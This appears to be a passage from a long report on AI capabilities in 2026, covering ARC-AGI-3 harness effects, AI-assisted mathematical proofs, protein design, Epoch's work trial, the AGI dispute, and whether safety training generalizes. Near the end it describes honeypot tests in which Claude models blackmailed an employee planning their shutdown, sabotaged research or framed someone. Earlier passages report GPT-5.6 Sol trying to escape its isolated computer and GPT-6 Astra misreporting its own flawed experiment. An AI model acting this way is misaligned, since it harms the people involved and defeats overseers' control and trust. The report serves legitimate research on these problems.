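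The human baseline is stricter than it sounds because it is the median for only the people who finished a level. It excludes those who gave up, and half of those who finished were slower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. The table shows how the scores on the semi-private games have changed since then. A *provider adapter* is a harness that uses the memory features a company built for its own model.

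| 2026 | System | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for Claude Fable 5.2 is 97.7 percent. Faisal gives 81.2 percent for the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from an adapter.

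With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

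### What each harness retains

Each time a language model has to choose an action, the harness sends it a block of text. Whatever the harness leaves out is lost to the model, even the model's own reasoning from a moment before.

OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July to two causes in the foundation's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record whenever it exceeded 175,000 characters.

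OpenAI changed both settings to keep the private reasoning and to replace deletion with *compaction*, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation now publishes scores for both arrangements. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning, which the examiners cannot read, and uses compaction. The difference is largest when the model does little reasoning before each move, because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out again. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98 percent with the adapter. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7 percent with the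 standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws attention to this gap, but its title gives the harness too much credit. The adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, which the human players also had. Adapters also cannot explain why the best score with the foundation's own harness has risen from under 1 percent to 81.2 percent in eight months.

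The standard score is still worth reporting because a common harness allows fair comparisons between companies. The foundation also argues that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Examiners can use the standard harness to test how well a system takes notes, but to find out whether it can solve an unfamiliar game, they should use the harness that lets it remember.

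### How much the harness builders supplied

Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model approach each game as a physicist would. The model first identifies which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and tests the program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. When the program is good enough, the model uses it to plan moves before making them in the real game.

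The Schema harness scored 99 percent on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the harness replayed it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result, which accounts for part of these scores. The harness builders had also been able to play every game in the test.

Other people tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games with harnesses that provided less. The figure for Jeremy Berman, an independent developer, comes from *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

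| Harness | What its builders supplied | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's own | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | The model's past reasoning, with summaries | 38.3% |
| Berman's | A computer without internet access, a command for making moves, and a log of the game | 73.7% |
| Schema | A procedure for writing, testing and using a program that predicts the game | 95.35% |

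The comparison is rough because the tests used different amounts of reasoning and only Schema replayed the weak games, but the score rises with each addition. The model gained the most from having a computer to write programs on. The physicist's procedure added at most about 22 points more.

None of these harnesses contains the rules of a game, but Schema's builders supplied a good way to find them. Their procedure suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because the games are turn-based and deterministic, and their rules never change. It would be harder to write a program that accurately models a burst pipe or a business negotiation. Schema's builders had therefore foreseen the kind of problem, though the model still had to solve each game.

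Newer models seem to need this help less. Berman gave Claude Opus 5 the same plain set-up, and it scored 96.2 percent on the public games. He didn't ask it to write any tools, but it wrote 269 programs with almost 12,700 lines of code in total. It started from scratch in each game, and wrote a program to read the grid every time, a search function in 23 games and a working simulator in nine. GPT-6 Astra also built its own tools when it had a computer. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. So Opus 5 and Astra worked out much of the Schema procedure for themselves. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, also reports that a simple harness that lets a model search a log of the game scored about as well as Schema and used roughly a sixth to a quarter of the tokens, the units of text that companies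 charge for.

A harness can also contain so much of the solution that it works on nothing else. Noqta reports that the foundation tested a harness built for particular public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game and 0 percent on another. Testing a harness on different games is a better way to find out what its builders supplied than arguing over the code. When the software company Symbolica announced a high score on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, it described its harness as general. Chollet replied in the discussion under lairv's post, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific", and told readers to look at its prompts. Testing it on a few hidden games could have shown how much that mattered.

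### Whether companies trained on similar games

Developers can help a model through its training as well as through the harness. Once a test's format is public, a company can produce thousands of games like the 25 public ones and train its model on them. The model would then do better on hidden games even if none of them had leaked.

Some evidence suggests that this could have happened. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, NVARC won the 2025 competition partly by making new ones, and Gemini 3 recognized the format. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones with the same harness. The public games may have been in the model's training data, but they may also just be easier.

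The differences between companies are also suspicious. In October and November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 percent in October, although it had reached 78.1 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Training on similar games by the leading companies but not by DeepSeek could explain the gap, but so could DeepSeek's model being generally worse at long tasks or running without an adapter.

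The harness experiments, however, suggest that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol heavily on games of this type to do well on the benchmark. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and then to 95.35 percent with Schema, without any further training. Most of the ability was therefore already in the model in July, when its official score was so low. If OpenAI had trained it heavily on such games, it would probably have noticed that the official harness prevented the model from playing. OpenAI also reports that the model beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the end of its training data. The game is very different from ARC-AGI-3, but it is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about the original.

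GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent is harder to interpret. The games were semi-private, so the model probably had not memorized them, but practice on similar games would have helped even with hidden ones. Astra invents a compact notation for each game to track positions, rules and plans. It might do this because it is good at unfamiliar problems in general, or because its training rewarded such notes in thousands of similar games.

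Researchers could test this without seeing any company's training data. They could ask people who have never worked on ARC to design games with different controls and a different display, and adjust them until untrained people found them about as hard as ARC-AGI-3. If Astra did equally well on both, practice with the format would not be the main explanation. If its score fell much further than people's did, practice would probably be the main explanation.

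The systems under test can also make secrecy harder to maintain. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to escape its isolated computer and search the internet for answers in 7 of Berman's 25 sessions, while Claude Opus 5 never tried. Answers to public games may well be online, so an examiner who allows internet access could end up measuring how well a system searches.

### Hidden instances and unforeseen kinds of problem

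This suggests that a hidden problem in a known format is a weaker test than a kind of problem the developers did not foresee. Keeping the problem hidden can rule out stored answers, but developers can still choose the model's training data, tools and procedures to suit the format.

Moving from puzzles to games, a new kind of problem, lowered GPT-5.6's score much more than people's. In the same month, the model scored 92.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. People averaged 60 percent on the puzzles and an estimated 48 percent on the games. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scoring methods, and much of the model's drop was due to the harness. But even with its memory restored, and on the public games, which look easier, the model scored only 38.3 percent, more than 50 points below its puzzle score.

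A defender of the models can point out that Berman's harness, which was not designed for ARC, brought the score back up to 73.7 percent. On this view, the model could have handled the new kind of problem from the start if somebody had let it use a computer. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the first scores on a new kind of test can be too low, because they may measure whether anyone has set up the system properly rather than what it can do. OpenAI's staff had to read the records, notice that the model kept forgetting and change the settings, although this was a small repair because OpenAI already used the new settings in its own products.

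New kinds of problem also become familiar to developers. ARC-AGI-3 was just over five months old when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it, and every developer had been able to study the public games. Scores were lower in the competition, which gave entrants less computing power and no internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, which left the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 unclaimed.

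ARC-AGI-3 is also a closed environment in Xu's sense. The foundation says its games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Every hidden game has a solution that its designers knew before any system played it.

The foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Such tasks would be closer to an unforeseen kind of problem, because the examiners could not specify the right answer in advance. They would need another way to judge the results, and people often disagree about whether an idea is new or good. The foundation will also have to explain the format to the people who take the test, and developers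 can start practising for it that day.

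## What AI systems in use have done beyond their developers' plans

In 2026, AI models helped settle three famous open problems in mathematics. Developers could not have given the models the answers, as they could with a leaked puzzle, because nobody knew them yet. General-purpose models also designed proteins and controlled a simulated robot, tasks that developers usually leave to specialized systems. The table classifies these cases by the three senses of "unforeseen" from the discussion of counterexamples: the instance, the solution and the kind of problem.

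| Case (2026) | Who chose the problem | What was unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | OpenAI, which ran its model on a collection of problems | The solution |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | The mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question | The solution |
| A bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, August | Nobody asked for it | The solution, and that the model would work on this problem |
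| Riemann hypothesis, November | The mathematician Levent Alpöge | Much of the solution |
| Protein design, November | OpenAI | The individual designs |
| Control of a simulated humanoid, November | The testing firm Artificial Analysis | The instances, and possibly the kind of problem |

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if there are n points in a plane. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by shrinking it so that a longer distance became one unit. For example, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink a large grid until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8n unit pairs. Other distances give more pairs on larger grids, but the gain grows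 very slowly. Erdős's total was n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n increases.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The proof starts from Erdős's grid. If we write the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers, and the 16 neighbours correspond to different ways of factoring 65. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of larger number systems, in which a number can factor in many more ways. The added complexity of larger systems usually cancels this gain, but the model limited the complexity by using a known construction based on work by Golod and Shafarevich.

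Each number in these systems has many coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. The model found many numbers whose size is 1 in every coordinate. The last step takes a bounded set of numbers and keeps only one coordinate of each. If two numbers in the set differ by one that the model found, the points kept from them are exactly one unit apart.

For infinitely many values of n, this produces at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model did not calculate δ. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, refined the result and raised δ to 0.014.

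OpenAI's staff chose the collection of Erdős problems, but they had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation. The nine mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it. For example, Sawin realized that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

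OpenAI had foreseen the kind of problem, since it gave the model a list of such problems to solve, but neither OpenAI nor the specialists had foreseen the solution. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says people missed it because few were likely to do everything it required. A good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the conjecture, seriously try to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number systems, and know the relevant number theory.

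Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalize the best known construction, and the third to try a sequence of larger and larger number systems. He guesses the full list would be fairly short. His measure resembles Chollet's generalization difficulty, and by either standard, a proof that people failed to find for decades can still be fairly close to what an expert already knows.

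Gowers also points out that an expert without a hint can try every possible one. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit hints. A model with encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics and plenty of time can make many such attempts, so he suspects that AI has an advantage on problems whose proofs need only short hints. He does not expect AI to be limited to such problems for long.

The proof also creates a difficulty for Xu. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so his axiom about learning implies that it had no intelligence while it was writing a proof that Gowers would have recommended to a leading journal. Xu could reply that the model adapted as it reasoned, because its later steps depended on what it had found earlier. He would then have to accept that a language model can adapt during ordinary use as well as during training.

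### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

If the slope of a polynomial in one variable is constant and not zero, its graph is a straight line, and each output comes from exactly one input. The Jacobian conjecture extends this idea to polynomial maps that turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n. It says that if the Jacobian determinant, which takes the place of the slope, is constant and not zero, another polynomial map can reverse the first. Terence Tao explains the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

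The counterexample turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others:

- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

John Baez (2026), a mathematical physicist, explained how to check the example. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Tao noted that the example is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force, so it differs from the answers that Turing's exhaustive search could find.

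On social media, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the counterexample. People therefore specified the problem but did not foresee the solution.

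The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. Of the mathematical cases, this comes closest to a problem that nobody had set, although it is closely related to the one the staff member had set.

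On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

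Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof repeats one kind of step many times. Claude suggested, for example, using about √X repetitions for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

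Much of the solution was therefore unforeseen, but the problem was not, since it was among the best known in mathematics. The timing also surprised experts. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

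The unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. Kriuk's strict test calls a system narrow if a human has to intervene when circumstances change, and Alpöge may have done some of the adapting. Gowers thought that the unit distance proof might need only short hints. The Riemann proof is better evidence on this point, because it is much harder to explain that way. It is long, and a number theorist quoted by Quanta Magazine said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

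### Successes and attempts

Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who discussed the unit distance proof, observes that people usually choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. The best mathematics that AI has produced on its own has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If a model solves 2 percent of a list of 1,000 problems, its developers can announce 20 successes. A reader who sees only those 20 could easily think that the model solves most of the problems it tries.

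Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so AlphaEvolve's performance was unusual for how many areas a single system covered. His team also found that the system did better when they encouraged it with phrases such as "You can do this", though they did not know why.

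OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. Williams puts the number at 706, while the Quanta article that Torres summarizes gives 377, most of them from a single prompt each. Neither figure shows how often the model failed, which makes the successes harder to judge.

One correct proof is enough to show that a machine can find a solution its developers did not foresee, however many failures came before it. But it does not show how often the machine will succeed or how wide a range of problems it can handle. Both definitions of general intelligence depend on that range, at least in their more demanding versions.

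The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a cherry-picked example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that after earlier results people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, so nobody could have chosen it after seeing which problems AI had solved. Claude's failed attempt in August should still be counted. And because the problem was already so famous, the proof is weak evidence about how AI handles kinds of problem its developers did not foresee.

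### Designing proteins and controlling a humanoid

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof completely. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, an AI model might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Two results from November 2026 give evidence of how well general-purpose models do in fields where success depends on what happens in the physical world or a simulation of it.

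OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets.

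That percentage is more informative than a single successful protein because it takes the failed designs into account. To judge how good it is, we would need to know how many designs from specialized models or human experts bind the same targets. Specialized models also helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general-purpose models did not do all the work. The successful designs are unforeseen solutions to problems that OpenAI specified.

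In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. At least one developer already had this kind of problem in mind, although moving a body would seem to be a new kind of problem for a language model trained mainly on text. Anthropic's own comparison of its models in November included a test of robot control. Without knowing how much robot data each company used, we can't tell whether a model can extend its other abilities to movement or was trained for it.

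The robot result is still good evidence of breadth, because the same model can also reason about mathematics and write programs. The 39 failures show why an examiner should not treat some success in a field as mastery of it.

### Epoch AI's trial

Besides compiling its benchmark index, Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff chose from their regular work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The staff judged the results by the standard they expect of employees. Each task has a rubric that lists what good work should include, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

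*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a first round of tests in October, with six models and five categories of work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of newer models in November. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center.

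A score of 65 percent does not mean that a model can do 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have passed the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple chart.

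In a research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities and did not recognize that its own set-up had caused them. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

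The experiment that went wrong is especially relevant to the unforeseen-problem definition because nobody had planned for the missing answers. A good researcher would have treated them as a problem to investigate. Astra had to notice the problem before it could solve it, as Langley's underwater vehicle must notice that the water has changed. In the mathematical cases, however, a person usually stated the problem. Success at problems people have already identified is therefore weak evidence that a system will notice new ones on its own.

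Epoch's results have their own selection effect, which makes the models look worse than they are across all of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The tasks also come from one small organization with its own standards. But Epoch chose them because its staff do them, not because they would make an impressive announcement, so the trial helps balance the evidence from the mathematical successes.

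The models are improving quickly. When Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. The trial is therefore evidence about the models of late 2026, not evidence of a permanent limit.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 led to a public argument about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive said AGI was here. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call the model AGI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected to the announcements.

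The evidence from paid work does not support the claim that Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Astra completed about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and did not meet Epoch's standard on any task in the October trial. A claim that AGI has arrived is easier to defend under a looser definition based on breadth, which requires competence at many tasks but not at most jobs. A fixed range of skills could satisfy that definition, so a high score on unfamiliar games would hardly matter.

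ARC Prize defines general intelligence differently, as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition centers on learning, but "any skill" also requires breadth. Astra met the efficiency condition on ARC Prize's games, at least when efficiency is measured by the number of actions, but those games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, defines general intelligence by breadth. Its standard is much stricter than a general claim to competence, because a single serious gap in its ten domains disqualifies a system. Someone who holds this definition can accept Astra's score on the games and still ask whether the model can remember what happened last week.

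Astra's benchmark results are also uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest score on Epoch's overall index, 166, and a record 170 for mathematics. But it scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and they don't show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since people are also better at some things than others.

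OpenAI's charter and *A Definition of AGI* both require breadth but set different tests for it, while ARC Prize wants a system that can learn whatever people can. The dispute is therefore not simply between supporters of breadth and supporters of solving unforeseen problems. More games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would not resolve it, because all sides could accept the scores and still disagree about the definition. A trial in which Astra had to learn several unfamiliar jobs over some months, and notice for itself when something had gone wrong, would be relevant to all three definitions.

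## Whether safety training carries over to unforeseen situations

The choice between the two definitions also affects how people can check that a system is safe. An inspector can examine the office program one routine at a time, because it does only its thousand jobs. The warehouse robot is harder to check. Before the flood, its makers might have confirmed that it stops for people and stays in its lanes, but they would have had no reason to check whether it would block a fire exit with pallets while building a bridge. If general intelligence includes solving problems that nobody foresaw, an inspector's list of checks will always omit some situations that matter.

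### Checking what a system is trying to do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that engineers will have to verify what a generally intelligent system is trying to do, because they cannot verify its behaviour in every situation. In one of their examples, a toaster's designer considers how the heating element will affect bread, but the purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind. If somebody puts cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire. Nuclear engineers also plan for events they can foresee, such as a failed valve, and design the reactor so that none of them causes a catastrophe.

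Deep Blue's programmers could not store a move for every chess position because there are too many positions. If they had entered the moves they thought best, the computer would have played no better than they did. They gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a general system needs a similar guarantee about consequences, for example that it looks for actions that do not harm people. To meet this requirement, a system must be able to foresee what its actions will lead to, which a toaster cannot do.

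They admit that such a guarantee sounds strange, like an engineer promising that his airplane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. But they see no other guarantee that could cover unforeseen problems, so they want a way to inspect the system's thinking and to tell a justified assurance from a hopeful one.

No finite list can cover an open environment, so that part of the argument is sound. But engineers can also limit what a system is able to do. A robot with very weak motors cannot crush anyone, in a flood or anywhere else, whatever it is trying to do. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options as separate tasks. However, limits also make a system less useful. A model that cannot send email is safer, but it cannot do much of an office worker's job.

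Good aims are not enough either. A robot trying not to hurt anyone could still build a bridge that collapses under somebody. The requirement about consequences works only as well as the system's predictions, which are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Developers train a neural network by rewarding or correcting its behaviour, and it may learn an aim that fits the training but is not the one they meant. Deep Blue's programmers did not face this difficulty because they wrote the rules of chess into the program, including what counts as winning.

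### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. In one of them, the researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not memorize a route, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

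In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same rewards, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

An examiner who only counted coins could have missed the problem and seen partial success. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

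Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what the agent was aiming for. When they let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, so its aim was apparently to move right and not to reach the wall. However, the agent also had a second component, which estimated future reward during training, and these estimates were highest just before the wall, so the two components had learned different aims. This complicates Bostrom and Yudkowsky's proposal, because a system may not have a single aim for an inspector to verify.

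Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test for telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill. It compares two probabilities for a record of the agent's movements, τ:

- **p_agt(τ)** is the probability of those movements if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals it might have.
- **p_dev(τ)** is their probability if the agent is following a rule that has no goal, averaged over possible rules.

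If the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a very small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a program that got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow larger and more complex, so it cannot be used to verify the aims of a modern language model.

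Training can teach an agent a goal that carries over to situations not included in the training. In CoinRun, the agent did much better once the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent could train with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level and then collect them anywhere.

But the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position. Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Developers who had never thought of yellow gems would not have known to train the agent to tell them apart from yellow lines.

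*CoinRun* tested a remedy that requires less foresight. Its ACE agent kept learning on the new levels without any information about rewards there, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent that learns this way can correct its goal through experience, but only after it meets the new situation, so the method helps little if the agent's first mistake is serious.

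### Teaching Claude the reasons

The CoinRun agents learned from rewards in one small game. Language models also learn from text about good and bad conduct, so developers have more ways to influence the models' aims. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several of these methods at Anthropic after Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests *honeypots* because they tempt a system to misbehave.

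Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had not prepared the models to act on their own, so the models fell back on expectations from their pre-training, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

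The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of examples. Anthropic had pre-trained this model before publishing the dilemmas, so its pre-training data could not have included them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of honeypot. The rate was 22 percent without extra training.

| What the examples showed | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
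|---|---|---|
| An AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of these ethical discussions | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In one of the advice examples, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect 20 or 25 percent of the network, instead of 10 percent, without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

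The advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

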